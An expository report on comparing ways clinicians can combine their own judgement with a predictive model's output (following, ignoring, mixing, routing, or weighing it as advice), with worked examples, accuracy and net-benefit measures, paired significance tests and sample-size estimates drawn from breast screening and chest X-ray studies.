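# Testing which way of using a predictive model gives the most accurate clinical decisions

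## The ways a clinician can use a model's prediction

In medicine, a predictive model is a statistical formula or an AI system that turns data about a patient into a diagnosis, a risk or a probability. Models range from short equations over age, symptoms and blood tests to neural networks that take in a whole X-ray. Most don't make the decision alone, because a clinician sees the output, often after forming a view of the case. The clinician can adopt the model's output every time, disregard it, treat it as advice, average it with their own estimate by a formula, or leave certain patients to the model altogether. Each of these is a strategy, meaning a rule for turning the clinician's judgement and the model's output into one decision. The strategy's accuracy matters more than that of the model or the clinician alone, because the strategy produces the decision that affects the patient.

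### One scan, five strategies

In routine breast screening, a model often flags a scan that the radiologist has read as normal. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report running a commercial AI tool alongside the usual human readers for 10,889 women in Aberdeen in 2023. The tool flagged 1,345 scans that the readers had not recalled. Readers then looked at all 1,345 again, called 55 of the women back for tests and found 11 cancers. The flags were therefore useful, but most seem to have been false alarms, although this can't be confirmed until the three-year follow-up is complete.

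The numbers in this example of her case are invented. The radiologist thinks the probability of cancer is 1%, the model's output is 9%, and the screening service recalls anyone at 4% or above. The clinician's probability is *h*, the model's is *m*, and the 4% recall threshold is *t*.

| Strategy | Rule | Decision for this woman |
|---|---|---|
| Following the model | Recall if *m* ≥ *t* | Recall |
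| Ignoring the model | Recall if *h* ≥ *t* | No recall |
| Weighing the output as advice | The clinician sees *m*, thinks again and decides | Unknown until the clinician has done it |
| Mixing | Recall if *wh* + (1 − *w*)*m* ≥ *t*, with the weight *w* fixed beforehand | Recall if *w* is ½ (the mix is 5%); no recall if *w* is ¾ (the mix is 3%) |
| Routing | Use *m* for some patients and *h* for the rest, as a rule on the patient or the output dictates | Depends on the rule |

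All five ways start from the model's output and the clinician's unaided judgement, which is what the clinician concludes before seeing that output. Mixing the two can be done without probabilities. If both answers are simply yes or no, a service could recall a patient when either answer is yes, or only when both are. This woman would be recalled under the first rule but not the second.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a routing rule called decision referral. The model's output is final for scans that it rates as confidently normal or highly suspicious, and radiologists decide the uncertain ones. If the model's prediction of 9% counts as uncertain, the radiologist's reading stands and the woman is not recalled. A different rule might use the model's output for everyone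 attending their first screening, and she would then be recalled if this were her first.

The choice of strategy affects the decision only in disagreement cases, where the unaided judgement *h* and the model's output *m* fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. If they fall on the same side, then following, ignoring, routing and averaging all give the same decision. This is why *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* ties the effect of AI on recalls and workload to how often the AI and the humans disagree.

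Following, mixing and routing are rules that a computer can apply exactly. If a file records the clinician's unaided judgement *h* and the model's output *m* for each patient, a computer can work out what each rule would have decided without asking clinicians to do anything new. This is called replay. Ignoring the model can be scored from the same file, because the decision is already recorded as *h*.

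Weighing the prediction as advice is different because a person carries out the middle step of the rule. The result is an assisted judgement, the conclusion the clinician reaches after seeing the output, and no formula gives it in advance. In Aberdeen, the second look led to a recall for 4% of the flagged scans. In the German screening programme, Eisemann and colleagues studied an alert that appeared when a radiologist had read a scan as normal but the AI tool rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times (48%), and 204 of the women concerned turned out to have cancer. Part of the difference must come from the strength of the flag, since the German alert appeared on fewer than 1% of scans, while the Aberdeen readers had to reconsider 12%. But the tools, readers and procedures also differed, so neither percentage can be taken as a general rate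 at which radiologists act on advice.

When the prediction arrives also matters. In the usual experiment, a clinician reviews a case, sometimes gives a first answer, and then sees the prediction before deciding. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) points out that a hospital may use the same tool for triage or as a bedside alert, and that a prediction that appears after the doctor has entered the order may be unnecessary.

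### Two opposite meanings of "defer"

The word "defer" can confuse people who read across this literature. When philosophers and ethicists write that a clinician defers to an AI system, they mean that the clinician yields to it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes two versions of this. Under preemptionism, the output of a reliably superior system replaces the user's own reasons, which amounts to following the model. Under the "total evidence" view, the user weighs the output as advice, alongside other reasons.

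Lange defends the total evidence view, but his detailed version is closer to following than the name suggests. The user defers by default, except when the question is outside the domain where the system was validated, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not use. A clinician who decides against the model in selected cases like these is overriding it. Overriding adds human discretion to the rule, so a computer can no longer replay it exactly. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* uses "deference" in the same sense, and contrasts it with overruling the system and with seeking a second human opinion.

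In machine learning, "defer" has the opposite meaning. "Learning to defer" means training a system to hand a case over to a human. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), by Sun, Strong and Noble, a second model called a rejector chooses which cases to leave to the AI and which to pass to a human reader. Their best system "deferred" 38% of chest X-ray cases, meaning that humans decided them. An ethicist would take the same sentence to mean that the machine decided them. Using "following" for accepting the model's output and "routing" for assigning cases to the AI or a human avoids this ambiguity.

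### The peer model

In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) describe a "peer model", in which the clinician and the algorithm answer the same question and their answers then have to be reconciled. This is the arrangement most people picture when they hear of AI in diagnosis. The name links it to a debate among philosophers about how equally competent people should respond to disagreement.

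Grote and Keeling describe two ways to reconcile a clinician's judgment with an algorithm's prediction. The first mixes the two with equal weights, by adding the clinician's probability for each candidate diagnosis to the algorithm's and rescaling the sums to total 100%. If the clinician gives disease A 80% and disease B 20%, and the algorithm gives them 30% and 70%, the sums are 110 and 90, which rescale to 55% for A and 45% for B. The other way is to treat the algorithm as a second medical opinion. The clinician goes ahead with more confidence if the algorithm agrees, and otherwise has to work through the case for each answer.

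They also describe arrangements in which the clinician and the algorithm are not peers. In triage, the algorithm's output determines which patients see a specialist. In auditing, the clinician answers first, and the algorithm raises a flag only if, say, the clinician's diagnosis is missing from its list of plausible ones. The extra read in Aberdeen was an audit in this sense. Grote and Keeling observe that contests of "AI versus doctors" assume the peer model. They are wary of that model, partly because clinicians can rely too heavily on the algorithm and be misled when it is wrong.

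### How to measure accuracy

Every measure of accuracy compares a decision or a probability with a reference answer, which is the diagnosis or outcome that the researchers treat as correct. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply the common measures to a model called ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They use a single data set of 894 women with an ovarian tumour, 434 of whom had a malignant one.

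The **decision threshold** is the probability at or above which the clinician acts. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, and patients at or above it have more extensive surgery. A surgeon who accepts that threshold is willing to perform up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Choosing a threshold is therefore a medical judgement about harms, and clinicians consulted about ADNEX gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

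**Sensitivity and specificity.** Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the rule classifies as high risk. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX classified 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours as high risk, a sensitivity of 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the rule classifies as low risk, which was 296 of 460 women, or 64%. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. ADNEX classified 79% of all the women correctly, but when a disease is rare, even a useless rule can be correct for most people. In the Aberdeen study, screening found cancer in about 1% of the women, so calling every scan normal would have been right about 99% of the time.

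The **receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve** plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve was 0.91 for ADNEX, which means that for a randomly chosen pair of women, one with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, there is a 91% chance that the woman with the malignant tumour has the higher estimate. Random guessing would give 0.5. A clinician who only answers yes or no gives a single point on this plot, so a fair comparison with the model requires choosing a threshold for it.

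**Calibration** means that predicted risks match how often the disease occurs. For example, about 20% of patients with an estimate of 20% should have the disease. The area under the curve does not measure calibration. If all of ADNEX's probabilities were divided by 100, the area would stay at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold. In these data, ADNEX's probabilities were too low overall. They added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, which is 23% more.

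The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% for a patient who has the disease scores 0.04, an estimate of 30% for one who does not scores 0.09, and their average is 0.065. Giving every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half of them have the disease and 0.09 when one in ten does, so comparing Brier scores across different groups of patients can be misleading.

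Changing the reference answer can change all of these. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google mammography tool on the records of 115,973 women. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers found in the original screening round, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers found over the following 39 months.

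### Why the model's accuracy is not the accuracy of the decisions

Van Calster and colleagues warn against citing good discrimination and calibration as proof that a model can aid decisions. Those measures do not account for the consequences of each kind of error or for the clinician. *Modelling the Impact of AI Systems for Clinical Decision Support* (Neves and Marsh, 2021) shows that the same predictor has different impacts when used in different ways, even though its accuracy does not change.

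In a stylised example from Grote and Keeling, a clinician who grades knee pain from X-rays is right for 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, while an algorithm is right for 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients. With equal numbers in each group, both are 80% accurate. If each group is assessed by whichever does better on it, accuracy rises to 90%, even though neither the clinician nor the algorithm has improved. Grote and Keeling think that assigning patients by race like this would be ethically unbearable. They put the accuracy of averaging the two at 80%, but that does not seem to follow, because averaging two scores does not in general average their accuracies. The result depends on whether the errors fall on the same patients and how large they are.

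Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in real readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. Sending each case to either the AI or an unaided radiologist was no more accurate than using the AI alone. When the rejector, which assigns the cases, could also choose a radiologist who saw the AI's output, accuracy reached 97.5%. There is some reason to doubt the size of that gain, because the test replayed existing readings of a small set of cases and each "radiologist" answer pooled the readings of up to ten people. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues modelled 17 ways of fitting one tool into the screening service, using four thresholds. One workflow cut recalls by 12.2%, and another raised them by 12.0%.

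When people make the final decision, a model's advantage can almost disappear. On its own, the Google tool had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with the same version of the tool for 45,602 women. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated, mostly where the first two readings conflicted. Before arbitration, if a recall by either reader counts, sensitivity was 65.4% with the AI and 55.7% with two human readers. After arbitration, it was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers.

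The arbitrators had overruled the tool on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this kind of difficulty to argue that accurate recommendations are not enough, and that an algorithm has to change physicians' minds when the physicians are wrong. It is hard to blame the arbitrators much, though, because the tool had not marked the right place in 36 of the 84 cases with a recorded cancer location. They also correctly rejected 2,307 of the 3,124 recalls the tool had recommended for women without cancer.

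## How to compare the strategies on one set of patients

If one hospital follows a model and another ignores it, their results may differ because of their patients or staff rather than the strategy. Scoring every strategy on the same patients gives a cleaner comparison.

### The data table

The comparison needs a table with one row per patient. Each row holds the clinician's unaided judgement, the model's output, the assisted judgement if there is one, and the reference answer. Four invented patients show the layout:

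| Patient | Clinician | Unaided judgement | Model's output | Assisted judgement | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr A | 10% | 40% | 25% | Disease |
| 2 | Dr A | 30% | 15% | 30% | Disease |
| 3 | Dr B | 5% | 50% | 25% | No disease |
| 4 | Dr B | 45% | 5% | 15% | No disease |

Suppose treatment starts at a risk of 20%. Following the model is right for patients 1 and 4, ignoring it is right for 2 and 3, and an equal mix is right for 1 and 2. The assisted judgement is right for 1, 2 and 4. Following, ignoring and mixing have the same accuracy here, but they are wrong for different patients.

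Probabilities are more useful than yes/no answers. A "no" from Dr B for patient 3 could mean 5% or 19%, so an analyst can't sensibly average it with the model's 50%. Yes/no answers also depend on the threshold each clinician used, so the analyst can't use them to work out what would happen at a threshold of 10%.

Clinicians have to record their unaided judgement before they see the model's output. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues hid the tool's opinion from every reader until routine reading and arbitration were over. Recording who made each judgement also helps. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish study, simulated replacing either the first or the second reader with an AI tool. The second readers were more experienced and more accurate, so the researchers expected screening to find fewer cancers if the tool replaced them. Pooling all the readers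 into one "clinician" column would have hidden this difference between first and second readers.

Some rows will have no model output. The Aberdeen tool did not read 1,260 examinations, about one in ten, that fell outside its intended use. De Vries and colleagues left those women out, and they note that the improvements would look smaller across everyone who attended. A hospital can't leave such patients out, so a strategy needs a rule for them, usually that the clinician decides.

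### Replay, step by step

The analyst writes down every strategy before seeing how any of them performs. De Vries and colleagues listed all 17 of their workflows in an evaluation plan before they collected data, and named one as the primary workflow. In the primary workflow, the tool replaces the second reader when its result matches the first reader's decision not to recall a woman, and senior readers review any case that only the tool flagged. This workflow would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine reading, with up to 31% fewer human reads.

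They did not correct their tests for the number of workflows, partly because a service would adopt each one as a separate product. That seems reasonable for a service that has already chosen a workflow. A service that picks the workflow with the best result out of the 17 should expect somewhat worse performance than published, because the best of many results is usually partly due to chance.

The analyst next uses one part of the data to set the numbers that the strategies leave open, such as the weight in a mix, the cut-offs in a routing rule, and the threshold for the model. The analyst then freezes these numbers and scores all the strategies on the rest of the data. If the analyst chose the best weight for a mix and scored it on the same patients, the mix could never do worse than ignoring the model or following it, because these are the same as mixes that give the clinician a weight of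 1 or 0.

Thresholds set on earlier patients don't always flag the same share of new ones. The Aberdeen team set theirs using older data from the same site, where the tool had flagged 13.0% of women, but in the live study it flagged 14.6%. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the tool beforehand, but time and governance rules prevented this. The change is a nuisance for the service, but it makes the test more realistic, since any hospital that buys such a tool may see the same drift.

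Researchers can also choose a threshold at which the tool matches the clinician on sensitivity or specificity, then compare the two on the other measure. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* used this method on 257,671 stored Danish mammograms. One threshold gave the tool the same sensitivity as the average first reader, and another gave it the same specificity. The study then tested the tool alone against the first reader, and double reading with the tool as first reader against ordinary double reading.

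Once the numbers are fixed, a computer applies each rule to the test data and uses the assisted judgements unchanged. For each pair of strategies, the analyst then counts the patients for whom one is right and the other wrong.

The results should include two gains. The gain over the clinician, which researchers call augmentation, is how much a strategy improves on the clinician's unaided judgement. The gain over the better of the clinician and the model, usually called synergy or complementarity, is how much the strategy improves on whichever is more accurate alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity on a particular data set: a team achieves it if its loss, meaning its average error, is lower than both the human's and the AI system's on the same cases. Complementarity in this sense is a yes/no property, so the size of the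 gain needs reporting too. A team that achieves it on one set of patients may not achieve it on the next.

One gain can be positive while the other is negative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, many of them outside medicine. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The AI systems tested are now old, and the experiments may have given people little chance to learn when to trust them. A 2026 reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that most had overlooked design features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their cases turned out. It found tentative evidence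 that synergy, the gain over the better of people alone and AI alone, was higher in the studies that did tell them.

### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Suppose that a clinician and a model each give a yes/no diagnosis for 1,000 patients:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 730 | 120 |
| **Model wrong** | 70 | 80 |

Following the model gives the correct decision for 850 patients, and ignoring it gives the correct decision for 800. These two strategies disagree on 190 patients. A perfect arbiter, who always chose the correct decision when they disagreed, would be right for 920. No strategy that chooses between the two decisions can do better, because both are wrong for the other 80.

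Those 80 patients reflect error correlation, the tendency of the clinician and the model to be wrong about the same people. The model is wrong for 15% of patients and the clinician for 20%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong for only 3%, or 30 patients, and the perfect arbiter would be right about 970.

A real clinician who sees the output and sometimes overrides it will fall short of the perfect arbiter. Let *t* now stand for the share of the model's 70 correctable errors that the clinician overrides, and *f* for the share of the 120 cases where only the model is right that the clinician wrongly overrides. Each correct override adds a patient to the model's 850, and each wrong one takes a patient away:

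patients right = 850 + 70*t* − 120*f*

Overriding beats following the model only if 70*t* is larger than 120*f*, so the clinician must be more than 120/70, or about 1.71, times as likely to override the model when it is wrong as when it is right.

| Clinician's behaviour in disagreement cases | *t* | *f* | Patients right | Gain over the clinician | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
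| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 850 | +50 | 0 |
| Always overrides | 1 | 1 | 800 | 0 | −50 |
| Overrides at random, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 825 | +25 | −25 |
| Overrides with some skill | 0.6 | 0.2 | 868 | +68 | +18 |
| Perfect arbiter | 1 | 0 | 920 | +120 | +70 |

The clinician in the third row would look good in a study that measured only the gain over the clinician working without the model, since 825 correct diagnoses is better than 800. But overriding the model led to 25 fewer correct diagnoses than always following it.

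To exceed the break-even ratio, a clinician must be right in more than half of the overrides. The skilled clinician makes 66 overrides, of which 42 are right. Random overrides would be right only 37% of the time, because the clinician's first answer is correct in just 70 of the 190 disagreement cases. A clinician whose overrides are right more than 37% but less than half of the time is therefore better than chance at spotting the model's errors, but still makes the decisions worse. The break-even ratio depends on how many patients only the model gets right and how many only the clinician gets right. If those counts were 75 and 70, it would fall to 1.07.

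In this report, *t* corresponds to what *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls relative positive self-reliance, and 1 − *f* to what it calls relative positive AI reliance. The paper also uses the switch fraction, which is how often people change to the system's answer after first disagreeing with it. The switch fraction is easy to measure but is a poor guide to accuracy. The skilled clinician switches in 124 of 190 disagreements, or 65%, and gets 868 patients right. Someone who switched equally often but at random would get about 833 right.

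### Whether a difference could be luck

Every strategy decides for the same patients, so the comparison needs a paired test, usually McNemar's test for yes/no decisions. *TRIAGE* explains that this test uses only discordant pairs, which here are the patients for whom one strategy is right and the other wrong. If the two strategies were equally accurate, each should be right for about half of those patients.

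When only one of following and ignoring the model led to the correct decision, following was correct for 120 patients and ignoring for 70. If the two strategies were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3 times in 10,000. The same comparison between skilled overriding and following gives 42 patients to 24, with a *p*-value of 0.027. If an analyst compared the totals of 868 and 850 correct decisions as though they came from separate groups of 1,000 patients, the *p*-value would be about 0.25, and the advantage of overriding could be mistaken for chance.

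McNemar's test has several versions. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the plain and "mid-*p*" versions detect real differences more often than the exact conditional version or the one with a continuity correction. For the 42-to-24 split, the continuity correction raises the *p*-value from 0.027 to 0.036, so the choice will matter mainly in borderline cases. Measures that don't classify each decision as right or wrong need another method. De Vries and colleagues used bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples of patients from the data (50,000 times in their case) and measuring how much the result varies.

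**How many patients.** A study can estimate the number it needs from the share of patients on whom the two strategies differ, *d*, and the expected difference in accuracy, *δ*. For the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the formula is

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

Skilled overriding and following differ on 6.6% of patients, and their accuracies differ by 1.8 percentage points. Detecting that difference takes about 1,600 patients, including about 105 overrides. With only 1,000 patients, the study would have roughly a 60% chance of finding it. The number of patients needed rises quickly as the difference in accuracy shrinks. To detect a difference of one percentage point between strategies that differ on 5% of patients, the study needs about 3,900 patients, including nearly 200 on whom they differ. If the strategies differ on 19%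 of patients, it needs about 14,900, including 2,800 on whom they differ. It needs more in the second case because the same one-point difference means the two strategies are right almost equally often on the patients where they differ.

The value of *d* is hard to guess in advance. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, used this formula and set *d* to the sum of the two tools' expected miss rates. This assumes that the tools never miss the same patient, which is the most cautious assumption. In *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017) show how many extra patients such caution can require. They planned a study of whether adding a PET/CT scan would raise the sensitivity of tests for pancreatic cancer from 81% to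 90%. It needed 598 patients if the two procedures agreed as little as possible and 186 if they agreed as much as possible. After 187 patients, the procedures had disagreed on only 6 of the 82 who had cancer. McCray and colleagues recommend checking the agreement partway through and recalculating the sample size. This would also suit comparisons of strategies.

**Clinicians need to be sampled too.** The 70 and the 120 describe one clinician, or one particular group of clinicians, and another clinician may be better at catching the model's errors. Even a study of a thousand patients can't show this difference if one radiologist reads every scan. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several clinicians judge the same cases, usually with and without the model, and the analysis allows for the chance that the result would differ with other clinicians and other patients.

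Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how this affects sample size with a study comparing two ways of displaying MRI scans, designed to detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve. With five radiologists as readers, the study needs 126 cases if its conclusion applies only to those five people, 166 if it extends to other radiologists but only to the same cases, and 213 if it extends to both other radiologists and other cases. For that last conclusion, six readers would need 170 cases and eight would need 134, while with three readers even 2,000 cases would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about clinicians in general.

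Having the same clinicians work under both conditions is also more efficient. In the same example, eight readers who judge every case both ways produce 2,144 readings. A study with separate readers for each method would need 20 people and 2,700 readings for the same statistical power. But readers who see a case twice may remember it. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the usual precautions of shuffling the cases for each reader and leaving at least a month between two readings of the same case.

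Reader studies often collect both a score and a decision for each case, and the two may not agree. The readers in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* gave both, and the analysis treated readers and cases as samples. AI assistance modestly improved the area under the curve but did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy. A comparison of strategies should give more weight to the decisions because they directly affect patients.

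### When some errors cost more than others

Counting correct decisions treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Net benefit weighs them differently, and it takes the weights from the decision threshold. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, define it for *n* patients and a decision threshold *p*:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

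At a threshold of 10%, the weight *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1/9, the same nine-to-one trade-off as in the ADNEX example. At 5%, leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

This can reverse the ranking of the strategies. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. Among them, the clinician and the model are both right for 120, only the model for 10, only the clinician for 50, and neither for 20. Among the 800 healthy patients, the corresponding numbers are 610, 110, 20 and 60. The totals are the same as before, but the clinician misses fewer cases of disease than the model and raises more false alarms.

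| Strategy | Patients right | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only if both say yes | 860 | 120 | 60 | 0.113 |
| Follow the model | 850 | 130 | 80 | 0.121 |
| Ignore the model | 800 | 170 | 170 | 0.151 |
| Treat if either says yes | 790 | 180 | 190 | 0.159 |

The order by net benefit is the reverse of the order by accuracy. Ignoring the model has a higher net benefit than following it whenever the threshold is below about 31%. This comparison may understate the model's value, because its answers may come from a threshold that is too high for this disease. If the table included the model's probabilities, the analyst could lower its threshold to 10% and score it again, which is another reason to record more than yes or no. The analyst should also score two crude alternatives, treating everyone and treating no one. Here they score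 0.111 and 0, so every strategy in the table beats both, though the first strategy only narrowly beats treating everyone.

The mix of patients can change the ranking of the strategies even without any weighting. In the invented example, 20% of patients have the disease, and the model is right 85% of the time and the clinician 80%. If half of the patients had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would be right 78% of the time and the clinician 82%. Reader studies often include a much higher proportion of patients with disease than clinics see, because each reading then gives more information. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, gave 17 readers 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer. An analyst who uses such a set therefore has to weight the patients to match the proportions in real practice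 before comparing strategies.

Vickers and colleagues think that significance tests on net benefit do more harm than good. They imagine a model that predicts high-grade prostate cancer, tested on 600 men. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.1674, against 0.1574 for giving every man a biopsy. The difference is equivalent to avoiding biopsies in 9 of every 100 men without missing any more cancers. The *p*-value is 0.058, so a reader who required *p* < 0.05 would reject the model. At a threshold of 5%, even a study of 250,000 patients would have little power to show a benefit. They argue that the next patient needs a decision now, so the doctor should use the option with the highest expected benefit, and uncertainty should determine whether to do more research.

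This argument is good when the score includes everything that matters. But net benefit alone leaves out the price of a model and the time clinicians spend on it, so a hospital that doesn't yet own one has some reason to ask for a clearer margin.

Neves and Marsh put such costs into a model of a simulated predictor with an area under the curve of 0.84. The disease affects 30% of patients. Finding the disease is worth 5,000 units, missing it costs 500, a false alarm costs 50, and a consultation costs 100. The predictor can be used in three ways. It can replace the clinician, which amounts to following the model. It can filter patients, which is a form of routing in which only one of its two answers is final. It can also assist the clinician by giving advice.

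For assistance, they assume that clinicians who disagree with the predictor correct half of their own errors and never abandon a right answer. Each disagreement subtracts another 100 units for extra time and tests. They also consider clinician A, who is less accurate than the predictor, and clinician B, who is more accurate. The table shows the change in utility per patient at three of their five thresholds, from stricter (P2) to most sensitive (P5).

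| Use | Clinician | P2 | P3 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | A | +2.7 | +184.6 | not reported |
| Assist | A | +167.5 | +201.6 | +266.1 |
| Filter: predictor's "no disease" is final | B | −385.5 | −265.3 | −17.6 |
| Filter: predictor's "disease" is final | B | +266.6 | +310.7 | +384.3 |
| Assist | B | +122.4 | +146.9 | +187.8 |

At P5, the predictor does slight harm as a "no disease" filter and a lot of good as the other kind. Neves and Marsh had expected the "no disease" filter to help because it saves consultations. With this filter, however, either the predictor or the clinician can miss a sick patient, and the saved consultations don't make up for the extra misses.

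They conclude that assisting gains less than replacing, which doesn't match their own figures for clinician A. But the figures for replacing seem to leave out the 100 units saved on each consultation. Adding them raises the gains from replacing to about 103 and 285, so replacing beats assisting at P3 but not at P2. The order of the strategies therefore depends on whether one counts the clinician's time.

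The values are extreme, though Neves and Marsh say they are only illustrative. Diagnosing the disease in every patient without examining any of them would score 1,465 units per patient, more than any use of the predictor in the table. The assumption about assistance is also generous. In the 1,000-patient example, it means *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.5, so clinicians would be right about 860 patients, 10 more than if they followed the model. If they also gave up half of their correct answers where the model's answer differed, they would be right about 825. Neves and Marsh concede that their assumption may be optimistic, because cases that are hard for a clinician may also be hard for the predictor.

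### What published studies report

Few studies allow the full comparison. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led scoping review, covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 86 compared clinicians alone with clinicians using AI (87 elsewhere in the review). Among studies of diagnosis, 67 made that comparison, and 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. For the other 31, readers can calculate the gain over the clinician alone, but not over whichever did better alone, the clinician or the AI.

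The studies also measured the effectiveness of AI in different ways. Of 73 diagnostic studies with measurable outcomes, 39 used accuracy as the main measure, 12 sensitivity, 9 time or efficiency, 7 the area under the curve and 6 agreement between readers. Studies of screening and triage tended to measure speed and workload. Only 4 of 26 studies of treatment decisions measured patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths, while 16 measured things like perceived usefulness and ease of adoption.

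About 86% of the 140 studies reported positive findings, but "positive" could mean more accurate, faster or merely better liked. Strong and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an estimate of how well the collaboration works. It is close to useless for choosing a strategy, because a clinician who likes a tool and works faster with it may still be less accurate than the tool.

### Public data for replay

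Researchers can use a few public data sets to run their own comparison. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Collab-CXR, the one closest to the ideal table. The data set holds readings of 324 chest X-rays by 227 radiologists. Each row records a radiologist's probability for one finding, the model's probability if there is one, a reference answer, and whether the radiologist could see the model's output and the patient's history.

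The readings come from three experiments with different designs, so they aren't interchangeable. In the first, no radiologist saw the same patient twice, so there are no pairs of unaided and assisted judgements of one patient by the same radiologist. In the second, radiologists read the same 60 cases under every condition, with at least two weeks between sessions, and their answers showed no sign of influence from model outputs they had seen in earlier sessions. In the third, radiologists read 50 cases without the model and then with it. This gives direct pairs, but the assisted reading always came second, so some of the change may come from looking again.

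Collab-CXR's main reference answer pools the opinions of five specialist radiologists. The dataset has no confirmed diagnoses, because most chest findings have no definitive test. The radiologists assessed 104 findings, but the model, an older system called CheXpert, covers only 14 and uses only the image. Access to the images requires a data-use agreement with Stanford, according to *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which used the same 324 cases.

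RSNA's *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* contains radiologists' labels for images from the CheXpert test set. The radiologists agreed more than 90% of the time on collapsed lungs and on medical devices, but much less on pneumonia. An analyst who runs a model on the images can use the labels to replay following, ignoring and routing, but the dataset has no judgements made with a model's help. Access is by request. For skin lesions, the public HAM10000 image collection comes with readers' diagnoses from before and after they saw a model's output. The readers chose from seven diagnoses, so an analyst can't average their answers with the model's probabilities, as Collab-CXR allows.

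Collab-CXR is also limited by its size. It has many readings but only 324 patients, and a hundred radiologists reading the same X-ray still provide information about only one patient. If a clinician and the model disagreed about a given finding in 19% of patients, as in the worked example, there would be about 62 disagreements. That is enough to detect a split of 42 to 20, but usually not one of 35 to 27.

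## The case for following the model every time

The argument for following a model in every case is that clinicians who try to correct a model more accurate than they are tend to introduce more errors than they fix. The drawback is that the hospital cannot correct the model's mistakes. Psychologists developed most of this argument around short formulas, decades before modern AI, and much of their early evidence comes from prisons, colleges and psychiatric hospitals.

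### Formulas against clinicians

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest comparison they knew of, a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each offender were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

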